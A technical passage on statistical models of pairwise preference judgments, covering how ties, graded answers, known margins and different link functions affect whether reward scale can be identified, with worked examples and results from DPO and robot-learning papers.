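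## Ties and graded answers

Judges sometimes think two trajectories are about equally good, but the basic Boltzmann model doesn't allow for that answer. Researchers often discard such labels or, like Christiano and colleagues, split each one evenly between the two trajectories.

A tie is evidence that the gap in return is small. If judges report a tie whenever the gap seems smaller than some fixed amount, that amount might serve as the missing unit of return.

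### A threshold for noticing a difference

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. They reasoned that a judge's senses may not detect small differences, so they gave the judge a "threshold of sensory perception" (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

In return units, we call this the tie threshold δ. Let Δ be the true gap G(A) − G(B). The judge has a noisy impression of Δ, chooses A if the impression is above δ, chooses B if it is below −δ, and otherwise reports a tie. With logistic noise,

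log-odds that A wins = β(Δ − δ)

log-odds that B wins = β(−Δ − δ).

These are the odds that one trajectory wins rather than loses or ties. The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both trajectories' win probabilities from 1, and setting δ = 0 recovers the Boltzmann model.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2βΔ, and adding them gives −2βδ. Suppose A wins 60% of the comparisons, B wins 20% and 20% are ties. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for A and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 for B, so

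βΔ = (0.405 + 1.386)/2 = 0.90

βδ = (−0.405 + 1.386)/2 = 0.49.

Dividing one by the other gives Δ/δ = 1.83. The gap between A and B is therefore 1.83 times the judge's threshold, but the labels don't determine β, Δ or δ separately. If we multiply every return and the threshold by a, and divide β by a, all three probabilities stay the same. The offset is also undetermined, because the formulas use only differences between returns. Han, Tang and Xu (2024) note in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* that this holds for a broad class of comparison models, including those with ties.

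If we know from another source that δ is 2 return units, the scale ambiguity disappears, and we get β = 0.49/2 = 0.245 and Δ = 1.83 × 2 = 3.65. These estimates can be rough. With 100 labels for this pair, the standard error is about 0.05 for β and about 1 for Δ.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) adds an "About Equal" answer to a Boltzmann model of choices between robot trajectories. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) represents this answer with a "minimum perceivable difference" between the options.

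However, a perceptual threshold may not be in return units. Bıyık and colleagues discuss the question of whether a robot arm should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. People can't tell these speeds apart, so we know something about their threshold in metres per second. To convert it into return units, we would have to know how much a change in speed affects the return, which is what the robot is trying to learn.

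### Davidson's model

In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a model of ties without a threshold. Write a = exp(βG(A)) and b = exp(βG(B)). The probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to

A wins: a,  B wins: b,  tie: ν√(ab).

The parameter ν determines how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists the model's main properties. Two equally good trajectories tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). When the judge picks a winner, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with log-odds βΔ for A over B.

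In the example, A wins three times as often as B, so βΔ = log 3, or about 1.10. The tie parameter is the probability of a tie divided by the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

ν = 0.2/√(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.58.

Unlike δ, ν has no return units. If we double all the returns and halve β, a and b don't change, and ν is still 0.58. Learning the exact value of ν from another source therefore wouldn't rule out any unit of return. The quantity τ = (log ν)/β does have return units, and we could treat it as a bonus or penalty for reporting a tie. But an analyst would need an independent way to measure τ, and Davidson's derivation doesn't provide one.

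The tie model also affects the estimated gap. The same labels give a βΔ of 0.90 under Rao and Kupper's model and 1.10 under Davidson's. Simpler treatments give other values. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three: discarding ties, counting each tie as half a win for each side, or counting it as a full win for each.

The table shows all of these fitted separately to two pairs. The second pair's percentages come from a Rao-Kupper judge with the same threshold and twice the gap.

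| Treatment of ties | βΔ for 60% wins, 20% ties, 20% losses | βΔ for 78.6% wins, 12.1% ties, 9.3% losses | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.90 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Davidson, or ties discarded | 1.10 | 2.14 | 1.95 |
| Half a win each | 0.85 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| A full win each | 0.69 | 1.44 | 2.08 |

If the treatments differed only in their unit, the last column would be the same in every row. The differences are small here, but they mean ratios of gaps, which are identified in the basic model, now depend on how the analyst treats ties.

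With labels for several pairs, we can test the tie models against each other. Fitting Davidson's model gives ν = 0.58 for the first pair and ν = 0.45 for the second, but a judge who follows the model would have the same ν for both. One pair isn't enough for this test, because each model has two free quantities to fit two independent percentages.

If a judge follows Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties also makes the remaining labels slightly inconsistent. Suppose A is better than B, and B better than C, each by the first gap in the table. The decisive answers have log-odds of 1.10 for each pair, but 2.14 for A over C rather than their sum, 2.20. Xing removed ties before testing the Chatbot Arena votes for cycles, so an effect like this could have contributed a little to the misfit.

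Other models separate the decision to name a winner from the choice of winner. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model to compare two texts and name the features on which they differ. If it leaves out a feature, they treat this as evidence that the texts have similar scores on it. If it names the feature, each text's probability of winning follows the logistic curve, with a correction for the order in which the texts appear. The formula for an omission is Davidson's formula for a tie with the score difference doubled, so omissions become rare faster than Davidson's ties as the scores move apart.

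### When known margins fix the scale

Knowing δ fixed the scale in the Rao-Kupper example. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) prove more generally when known quantities like δ are enough to fix the scale, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without first training a separate reward model. Khorasani and colleagues add a margin to each comparison, the amount by which the preferred response should be better.

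Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a set of comparisons with a common, unknown noise level. In the notation used here, comparing x with y gives a score

t = β(G(x) − G(y) − m),

where the margin m is known in return units and may differ between comparisons. The theorem states that the scores determine β and the gap in every compared pair if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences of one number per item. In other words, there must be no function h with m = h(x) − h(y) for every comparison.

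We can prove this for three items, A, B and C, with margins m(AB), m(BC) and m(AC). Add the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtract the score for A over C. The returns cancel, as in the earlier loop test, leaving

t(AB) + t(BC) − t(AC) = −β[m(AB) + m(BC) − m(AC)].

If the sum in brackets isn't zero, we can divide by it to find β. Each gap is then t/β + m. No function h can exist in this case, because differences of h would make the sum zero.

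If the sum is zero, such a function exists, with h(C) = 0, h(B) = m(BC) and h(A) = m(AC). For any positive a, we can then replace β by β/a and each return G(x) by aG(x) + (1 − a)h(x). The gap between x and y becomes a(G(x) − G(y)) + (1 − a)m. Subtracting m leaves a(G(x) − G(y) − m), and multiplying by β/a gives the old score, so the scores cannot determine β.

The running example, with returns of 6, 4 and 1 and β = 0.5, shows both cases. If every margin is 1, the scores are 0.5, 1 and 2. The scores combine to 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5 and the margins to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so β must be 0.5. If the margins are instead 1, 2 and 3, they cancel because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These scores do not determine β, since returns of 9, 6 and 2 with β = 0.25 and the same margins also produce them.

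In larger comparison graphs, known margins can fix the scale only if they fail to cancel around at least one loop. A graph without loops therefore leaves the scale open, however many items the judge compares. The basic Boltzmann model also leaves it open, because its margins are all zero and always cancel.

### A threshold seen from both sides

A known tie threshold satisfies the theorem's condition even if the judge compares only one pair. This follows from the theorem, but the paper does not claim it.

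The log-odds that A wins are β(G(A) − G(B) − δ), which is a score for A over B with margin δ. The log-odds that B wins are β(G(B) − G(A) − δ), which is a score for B over A with the same margin. A function h would have to satisfy both h(A) − h(B) = δ and h(B) − h(A) = δ. Adding these gives 0 = 2δ, which is impossible if δ is positive. The two scores therefore determine β:

β = −(log-odds that A wins + log-odds that B wins)/(2δ).

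With δ = 2, this is 0.981/4 = 0.245, as before. The tie option makes the two log-odds separate measurements. In a forced choice, the second would be the negative of the first, so their sum would always be zero.

The judge could also compare a trajectory with itself. A forced choice between the two copies gives no information about β or the returns. Under the Rao-Kupper model with βδ = 0.49, the judge would report a tie 24% of the time and pick each copy 38% of the time. The log-odds of picking a given copy are −βδ, so a known δ would again determine β. In practice, a person who noticed that the clips were identical would probably always report a tie, which no finite threshold in the model can produce.

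### Graded answers

Some surveys ask judges whether one option is "slightly better" or "much better". The standard model for such answers uses cut points to divide the range of possible impressions, and each cut point works like a tie threshold.

Han and colleagues describe a version with four answers and no ties. In return units, let κ be the cut point between "slightly better" and "much better". The log-odds that the judge prefers A at all are βΔ, and the log-odds that the judge calls A much better are β(Δ − κ). For the running example, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, a cut point of 3 gives these probabilities:

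| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is much better | 0.378 |
| A is slightly better | 0.353 |
| B is slightly better | 0.193 |
| B is much better | 0.076 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.731, so βΔ = 1. The log-odds of the first are −0.5, so β(Δ − κ) = −0.5 and βκ = 1.5. We learn that the gap Δ is two thirds of the cut point κ, but not the size of either. Under the model, the log-odds for "B is much better" must be −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so we can also use the last row to test the model.

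If κ is known, the same pair has scores with two different margins, 0 and κ. Khorasani and colleagues show that two different known margins on one pair are enough to find β, which here is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. But the words "much better" don't specify the cut point in return units. Coding the answers as 1, 2 and 3 doesn't measure it either, and also assumes that the steps between answers are equal.

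In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) get even finer answers by letting people place a slider anywhere between a strong preference for one robot trajectory and a strong preference for the other. In their model of a noiseless user, the slider's position is the gap in return divided by the smallest gap that the user would call a strong preference. That threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest gap in return between any two trajectories.

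If a user reserves the end of the slider for the largest gap in the running example, the position is 2/5 = 0.4 for A over B and 3/5 = 0.6 for B over C. The ratio of 2/3 can therefore be recovered from slider answers even when the user makes no mistakes, whereas only the order can be recovered from noiseless forced choices. Doubling every return also doubles the largest gap, so the slider positions stay the same. Wilde and colleagues likewise observe that the fraction and the largest gap always appear as a product. A slider with only three positions amounts to a question with the answers A, B and tie.

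### If the threshold comes from the judge's noise

The main objection to using ties or cut points as a unit is that the threshold may depend on the judge's noise. A judge who knows their impressions are unreliable might report a tie unless the difference is large compared with their usual error. The threshold is then δ = k/β for some fixed number k. The labels identify βδ, which equals k (0.49 in the first example) whatever the value of β, so knowing it doesn't help us find β.

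The table shows how the two kinds of threshold would respond if the noise in that example doubled, with the returns unchanged.

| Judge | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise, threshold 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Double the noise, threshold still 2 | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Double the noise, threshold also doubled to 4 | 49% | 23% | 28% |

If the threshold for reporting a tie is fixed, a noisier judge reports fewer ties, because noise more often pushes the perceived difference past the threshold. This seems unlikely for a judge who knows they are unsure, though it might fit one who doesn't.

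Labels from several judges could help to test this. If the judges share one return function, their winning probabilities and ties show whether they also share one threshold. But we must again assume that the judges' returns have the same unit, because the last row of the table also describes a judge with the original noise and threshold who cares half as much about the difference between A and B. Even if the thresholds were equal, we would still need to find their value in return units.

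The distinction also matters when noise varies between pairs. Without ties, if every pair has its own β, the labels determine only the order of the returns. With a common threshold δ in return units, each pair's labels would give Δ/δ whatever its β, so all the gaps would be known up to one common unit. If the threshold is instead proportional to the noise, each pair gives only βΔ and k, and the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. Similarly, Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the spacing of cut points can vary freely between prompts, it can absorb changes in the noise.

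Khorasani and colleagues derive a separate training method for each kind of threshold. They also tested whether strength labels indicate how reliable a preference is, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare two responses and rate how much better one is, from 1 to 3. They set aside one person's answer and kept the pair if everyone else agreed on the better response. That person agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength rating was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

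This is good evidence that strong preferences are easier to reproduce. But either a larger return gap or less noise would explain it, and the authors say they can't distinguish the two explanations with their check.

The training results don't settle the question either. With a small language model, the method based on a threshold in return units had a slightly higher win rate against ordinary DPO on one set of 400 prompts (58.75% vs. 58.25%), but the method based on a threshold in noise units had a higher win rate on another set of 800 (56.94% vs. 55.88%). With a larger model, the return-unit method did better on both sets. Also, the method that trains the better chatbot may not be the one that describes the annotators correctly.

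### What ties and strengths add in practice

Chen and colleagues tested whether tied pairs are useful for training language models. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The two translations with the largest difference in score formed a clear pair, and the two with the smallest difference formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 clear and tied pairs for one of the language pairs. For summarisation, about 14,000 pairs, or 15.3% of the data, counted as ties.

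Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better text labelled as the winner, made performance worse. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models could use the same pairs without performing worse. Including ties also kept the trained models closer to the original model, even with ordinary DPO.

None of this required a unit of return. Chen and colleagues set the threshold, rather than estimating it, so that equally good texts would tie half the time, which means βδ = log 3, or about 1.10. Their ties also came from automatic scores rather than from people reporting no preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, and suggests that preference datasets with ties labelled by people could improve the results.

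A dedicated tie model isn't always better than a simple rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model did clearly worse than all three simple treatments, both on estimated predictive accuracy and in a check of whether simulated results resembled the real ones. This was unexpected, and one possible reason is that Davidson's model has to predict three outcomes, while the simple rules first turn the data into wins and losses. For chatbot rankings, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls counting a tie as half a win straightforward, and considers the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models as alternatives.

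Strength labels have produced larger gains. Khorasani and colleagues' best method combines margins based on strength, a learned noise level for each prompt and a correction for response length. With the larger language model, a separate reward model scored this method's responses higher than those of ordinary DPO in 65.31% of cases on the 800 prompts. With one noise level for all prompts, the figure was 56.56%. Each result comes from a single training seed, so chance in training could explain some of the difference.

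The learned noise levels do not measure how noisy the annotators were. In HelpSteer3, only 12 of 22,756 prompts had comparisons between different responses whose margins met the condition of Theorem 4.1, and in the older HelpSteer2 none did. The method therefore estimates noise from features shared across prompts, limits it to between half and twice a standard value, and sets its geometric mean to 1. Khorasani and colleagues also excluded ties from training, which removed 22% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 6% in HelpSteer3.

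## Thurstone models and other link functions

No link function removes the scale ambiguity, so it is not specific to the logistic curve.

### One rule for every link function

Let Δ be the return difference G(A) − G(B), let s be a positive number that describes how noisy the judge is, and let F be the link function. Then

P(A over B) = F(Δ/s).

F increases with the return difference and satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x), so F(0) = ½ and it doesn't matter which trajectory we name first. In the Boltzmann model, F is the logistic curve and s is 1/β.

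Multiplying every return and s by the same positive number a gives aΔ/(as) = Δ/s, so no choice probability changes, whatever the shape of F. A constant added to every return cancels in Δ, as before.

If we know F and it is strictly increasing, we can recover Δ/s from a choice probability p as F⁻¹(p). This value replaces the log-odds used in the logistic case. It adds along chains of comparisons and sums to zero around loops, so the earlier proof still applies. On a connected comparison graph, the returns that fit the choice probabilities are exactly those of the form aG + b with a > 0.

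Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer, which gives a link function of this kind, running from 0.05 to 0.95. If the judge in the running example behaved this way, the ordinary log-odds would be 0.89 for A over B, 1.30 for B over C and 2.01 for A over C. The first two add up to 2.19, not 2.01, so the judge would fail the loop test for the logistic curve. Inverting the correct link would recover 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which pass the test because the first two add up to the third.

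### Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, the judge compares two noisy impressions, and the noise is normal. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation σ for every trajectory. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of √2σ, so

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ/(√2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the general rule with s = √2σ, so σ plays the same part as 1/β. A probability of 0.731 for A over B means that Δ/s is 0.616. The gap could be 2 with σ = 2.30, or 4 with σ = 4.59.

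*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses the standard names "probit" for the normal curve and "logit" for the logistic curve.

If we divide the log-odds by about 1.70 before applying Φ, the result always differs from the logistic probability by less than 0.01.

| Log-odds under the logistic link | Logistic probability | Normal probability after rescaling |
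|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

Although the two values in the last row look close, the error rates differ by a large factor. At log-odds of 6, the logistic judge makes a mistake about once in 400 comparisons and the normal judge about once in 4,700.

### Testing the shape of the link

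We can test a link function by using two comparisons to predict a third. Suppose a judge chooses A over B with probability 0.9 and B over C with probability 0.9. The logistic link adds the log-odds, 2.197 + 2.197 = 4.394, and predicts 0.988 for A over C. The normal link adds the z-scores, 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and predicts 0.995.

Other links give quite different predictions. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) point out that any continuous cumulative distribution function could serve as a link, such as that of the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. They also use a linear link, under which the choice probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each link to the running example, where the probabilities are 0.731 for A over B and 0.818 for B over C.

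| Link | Predicted probability of A over C, from 0.9 and 0.9 | Expected wins for C in 1,000 labels | Ratio of the two gaps in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.949 | 51 | 0.57 |
| Logistic | 0.988 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Normal | 0.995 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

If the logistic link is right, the number of wins for C in 1,000 labels has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The normal link's prediction is two standard deviations away, so we need about 1,000 labels for this pair to tell the two links apart. We must also already know the two probabilities of 0.9 accurately. Ruling out the Cauchy link takes only about 100 labels.

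Such a test shows the shape of the link but not the unit of return. If C won 12 times, we would favour the logistic link and conclude that A's lead over B is 2.20 times s, but we still wouldn't know s.

The last column shows that switching from the logistic link to the normal one changes the ratio of gaps by only 2%, so the choice between them hardly matters for gaps of this size.

### A separate noise level for each trajectory

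A judge may have a clear impression of one trajectory and a vague impression of another. Thurstone's model can allow for this by giving each trajectory X its own standard deviation σ(X):

P(A over B) = Φ((G(A) − G(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* applies this formula to language model responses, so that a response that people disagree about can have a large standard deviation.

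Rescaling all the returns and standard deviations together still leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged, so the absolute noise levels are never identified, but the relative ones might be. With n trajectories, there are n returns and n standard deviations. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, each of which is one equation.

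| Trajectories | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |

Three trajectories are too few to distinguish the three settings below. Suppose the judge chooses A over B and B over C with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 each, and A over C with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. All three settings fit these probabilities exactly.

| Standard deviations for A, B, C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
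|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the second row, for instance, the gap between A and C is 8 and the noise in their difference has standard deviation 4, which gives Φ(2). The probabilities still determine the order of the trajectories, but not which of the two gaps is larger.

With four or more trajectories, there are at least as many equations as unknowns, so the probabilities can identify the relative noise levels, but they don't always. If all the returns are equal, for example, every probability is ½ whatever the noise levels are.

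Even when the noise levels are identified, estimating them can require an impractically large number of labels. The example below adds a fourth trajectory, D, which is better than A. In the first setting, all four trajectories are equally noisy and evenly spaced.

| | D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting: return | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| First setting: standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
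| Second setting: return | 14.20 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Second setting: standard deviation | 4.73 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two settings give the same values for five of the six choice probabilities. For the sixth, D over B, the first setting gives 0.97725 and the second gives 0.97716. We would need about 10 million labels for that pair before the difference reached two standard errors. Yet D's lead over A is the same as B's lead over C in one setting and twice as large in the other.

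We can see the reason by starting from equal noise and choosing the unit of return so that s = 1. Each trajectory's noise then has a variance of ½. For a small number c, replace each return t by t + ct² and each variance by ½ + 2ct. The gap between two trajectories with returns t and u becomes

(t − u)(1 + c(t + u)).

The new s is √(1 + 2c(t + u)), or about 1 + c(t + u). Dividing the gap by s gives t − u again, apart from tiny terms in c². When the noise levels are nearly equal, comparisons therefore give little evidence about whether the gaps between good trajectories are larger or the impressions of them are noisier. Adding more trajectories doesn't change this, because the cancellation works for every pair.

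A typical language model dataset has one comparison per response, so 1,000 responses give only 500 equations for 1,998 unknowns. Any estimate of the noise levels then depends on how a network shares information between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* avoids this problem by adding outside information, in the form of labels that place each response above or below two fixed thresholds.

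### When nobody knows the link

So far, the analyst has known F. If F is unknown, there is no point in estimating s separately, because changing s just stretches F. We also can't convert a probability of 0.731 into a return difference, so it might seem that we can no longer measure gaps at all.

We can still compare gaps in return without assuming that the link function F is logistic or has any other particular form. If F is strictly increasing and the same for every pair, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, and a higher probability means a larger gap. Suppose we find trajectories X, Y and Z such that, in the chain A, X, B, Y, Z, C, the judge chooses each trajectory over the next with probability 0.622. All five steps are then equally large. B is two steps below A, and C is three steps below B, so the ratio of the gaps is 2/3.

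We can also infer the shape of the link from the same chain. The choice probabilities for gaps of one, two, three and five steps are 0.622, 0.731, 0.818 and 0.924, which fit the logistic curve. A judge with normal noise and the same probability for one step would choose A over C, a gap of five steps, with probability 0.941. These probabilities show how choice depends on the number of steps, but not how large a step is.

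The economist Gérard Debreu gave a general theorem of this kind in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. It has two main conditions. The first is that for any four options W, X, Y and Z,

if P(W over X) ≤ P(Y over Z), then P(W over Y) ≤ P(X over Z).

A judge whose choices depend only on return differences meets this condition, because G(W) − G(X) ≤ G(Y) − G(Z) rearranges to G(W) − G(Y) ≤ G(X) − G(Z). The second condition is that if one option beats W with a probability below q and another beats it with a probability above q, some option beats it with a probability of exactly q. Debreu proved that when both conditions hold, there are returns whose differences are in the same order as the choice probabilities, and that these returns are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

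Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a modern version for language models. Suppose two return functions, G and H, fit the same choice probabilities, each with its own strictly increasing link. Each probability corresponds to one difference under G and one under H, so some increasing function m converts differences under G into differences under H.

Take any three trajectories, and let u be the difference between the first and second under G, and v the difference between the second and third. The difference between the first and third is u + v. Under H, the three differences are m(u), m(v) and m(u + v). They must also add up, so

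m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting v = u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and adding u repeatedly gives m(ku) = k·m(u) for any positive whole number k. Applying this to u/k gives m(u/k) = m(u)/k, so m(qu) = q·m(u) for every positive fraction q. Since m is increasing, its values at fractions determine its values between them, so m(u) = au for some positive a. Every difference under H is then a times the difference under G, so H = aG + b.

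If the link F fits the comparisons with returns G, then the link that fits with returns H = aG + b must be F(x/a), which is F stretched by a factor of a. Unlimited comparisons can therefore identify the shape of an unknown link along with the returns, but they leave the zero point and unit undetermined.

### How rich the comparisons must be

The proof requires the equation to hold across the whole range of differences. Theorem 3 in Kallus therefore assumes that, for every possible difference u and every small difference v, some prompt has three responses with these differences, and that all three pairs can occur in the data. As before, b can vary between prompts, but a must be the same for all of them, in this case because they share one link.

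With only two responses per prompt, there are no triples, so the differences don't have to add up. We learn only that m is increasing and that m(−u) = −m(u), because swapping the two responses changes the sign of the difference. These conditions allow m(u) = u³, for example.

Three trajectories are also too few to determine the ratio of the return gaps. In the running example, the probabilities are 0.731 for A over B, 0.818 for B over C and 0.924 for A over C. With an unknown link, we can infer only that A's lead over B is smaller than B's lead over C. The gaps could even be 1 and 100, if the link equals 0.731 at 1, 0.818 at 100 and 0.924 at 101. Such a link would be strange, but it is increasing. Each additional trajectory narrows the range of possible ratios.

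The proof also requires the same link function for every pair. Kallus considers a weaker assumption, under which the noise must have median zero but its distribution can differ between pairs. The judge then chooses the better trajectory more than half the time, but the same majority can correspond to different return gaps in different pairs. Any returns that order every compared pair correctly therefore fit the comparisons, as they did when Xing gave each pair its own β.

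Strong assumptions about the returns can make up for this. Kallus notes that comparisons can still identify returns up to scale if the returns are weighted sums of known features. For example, if a return is a weighted sum of coins and gems, and people compare many mixtures of the two, the pairs on which people split evenly show how many coins a gem is worth. Kallus doubts that more flexible return functions can be identified.

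### Judges who err at a constant rate

Suppose a judge picks the better trajectory 90% of the time, whether it is much better or only slightly better. The link is then a step function of the difference in return, equal to 0.1 for negative differences and 0.9 for positive ones. It isn't strictly increasing, so we can't invert it. Any returns that put the trajectories in the right order fit this judge's choices.

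Choice probabilities also can't be used to measure gaps in return, because equal probabilities no longer mean equal gaps. The judge chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.9 each, although A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Debreu's first condition rules out this judge. Since P(A over C) ≤ P(A over B), the condition requires P(A over A) ≤ P(C over B), or 0.5 ≤ 0.1, which is false.

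We can therefore infer the relative sizes of gaps from noisy comparisons only if the judge's error rate depends on the size of the gap. A judge with a constant error rate gives us the same information as one who makes no errors, but we need repeated labels to obtain it.

An analyst who fitted a Boltzmann model to this judge would still get values for A, B and C, but their spacing would come from the model, not from anything the judge revealed. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit would space them evenly, because the data are the same for both gaps.

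### Training with the wrong link

Kallus tested how much a wrong link function harms a trained policy (the rule an agent or language model uses to choose what to do). The simulated judges followed a logistic curve that Kallus could gradually distort by splitting it in half and shifting the halves apart. The table shows the two extremes, in the units of the curve.

| Gap | Probability with no shift | Probability with a shift of 1.5 |
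|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.940 |

The distorted judges hardly notice small gaps but are nearly always right about large ones.

In the first experiment, a small neural network learned to choose among ten actions from 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated each test 1,000 times. Ordinary DPO, which assumes a logistic link, did about as well as the alternatives when there was no shift, and got worse as the shift grew. The method that did best throughout estimates the link while training the policy. At each stage, it computes the return differences that the current policy implies and uses the labels to estimate the choice probability at each difference. None of the methods needs the unit of return, because Kallus fixes in advance how far the trained policy may move from its starting point.

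This method also leaves the sign of the returns ambiguous, because the estimated curve doesn't have to be increasing. Negating all the returns and reversing the curve gives an equally good fit. Kallus resolves the sign after training by checking that responses with higher returns tend to win.

The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. A separate reward model supplied the true returns for two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and simulated judges compared the responses. Broadly as in the first experiment, DPO lost performance as the link became less logistic and the alternatives were more robust, but the method that estimates the link was less stable than before. Kallus ran this experiment only four times and recommends reading the results qualitatively. Since each prompt had only two responses, no prompt supplied a triple, so any information about the shape of the link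 had to come from the network's generalisation across prompts.

Zhang and Ying avoid estimating the link. Their method, Sign-SZPO, changes the policy slightly in a random direction and generates one trajectory from the old policy and one from the new. Judges vote on which is better, and the method moves the policy towards the winner, regardless of the size of the majority. Their earlier method, ZPG, works the same way but uses the logistic formula to convert the share of votes into a return difference, which determines the size of the step.

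The experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 101 simulated judges whose preferences followed either a logistic or a linear link. Online DPO, ZPG and the method that first trains a reward model assumed a logistic link in both cases. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy the judges prefer, assumed no particular link. The table shows the average true return of the final policies over 50 runs.

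| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model first | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With linear judges, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by only 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying attribute the difference to the wrong link function. They argue that ZPG still moves the policy in the right direction but takes steps of the wrong size.

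However, the experiment changed more than the shape of the link, because the linear judges were also less sensitive to small differences in return. Under the logistic link, the choice probability for small gaps rises by β/4 per unit of return, which was 0.00075 for HalfCheetah and 0.00025 for Hopper. Under the linear links, it rose by only 0.0005 and 0.0002. A wrong link can't hurt the evolution strategy, yet its return for Hopper fell by 22%. A cleaner test would give both links the same slope at zero. The results for the method that trains a reward model first provide little evidence about links, since it did badly even when its assumption was correct.

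### What a majority vote can miss

Ignoring the size of the majority has a cost when a policy's results vary from one trajectory to the next. Zhang and Ying give an example in which the old policy always earns a return of 1. The new policy earns 2 with probability ε. Otherwise, it takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. Its average return is

2ε + (1 − ε) × 0.2 × 5 = 1 + ε,

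so the new policy is always better on average. But a judge who never makes mistakes prefers its trajectory only when it earns 2 or 5, which happens with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε. The majority therefore favours the worse policy unless ε is above 0.375. For a Boltzmann judge with β = 1, the corresponding threshold is about 0.277.

The table shows how often three judges would choose the new policy's trajectory when ε is 0.1.

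| Judge | Probability of choosing the new policy's trajectory | Majority favours |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 0.28 | Old policy |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.44 | Old policy |
| Linear, 0.1 per unit of return | 0.51 | New policy |

The linear judge gets the right answer because the average of a linear function's values equals its value at the average input. This holds as long as no gap is large enough to push the probability to 0 or 1. The other two judges give too little weight to the occasional return of 5, which is much better than 1 but still counts as only one win.

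If we knew the link, we could estimate each trajectory's return from repeated labels and average the estimates for each policy. The average would be higher for the new policy for any of the judges whose link we can invert. Zhang and Ying instead propose showing judges whole batches of trajectories and asking which batch is better on average. With large enough batches, the majority favours the better policy whatever the link. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average the returns of many trajectories accurately, and their robot experiments used batches of one.

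## Outside information that fixes the zero and the unit

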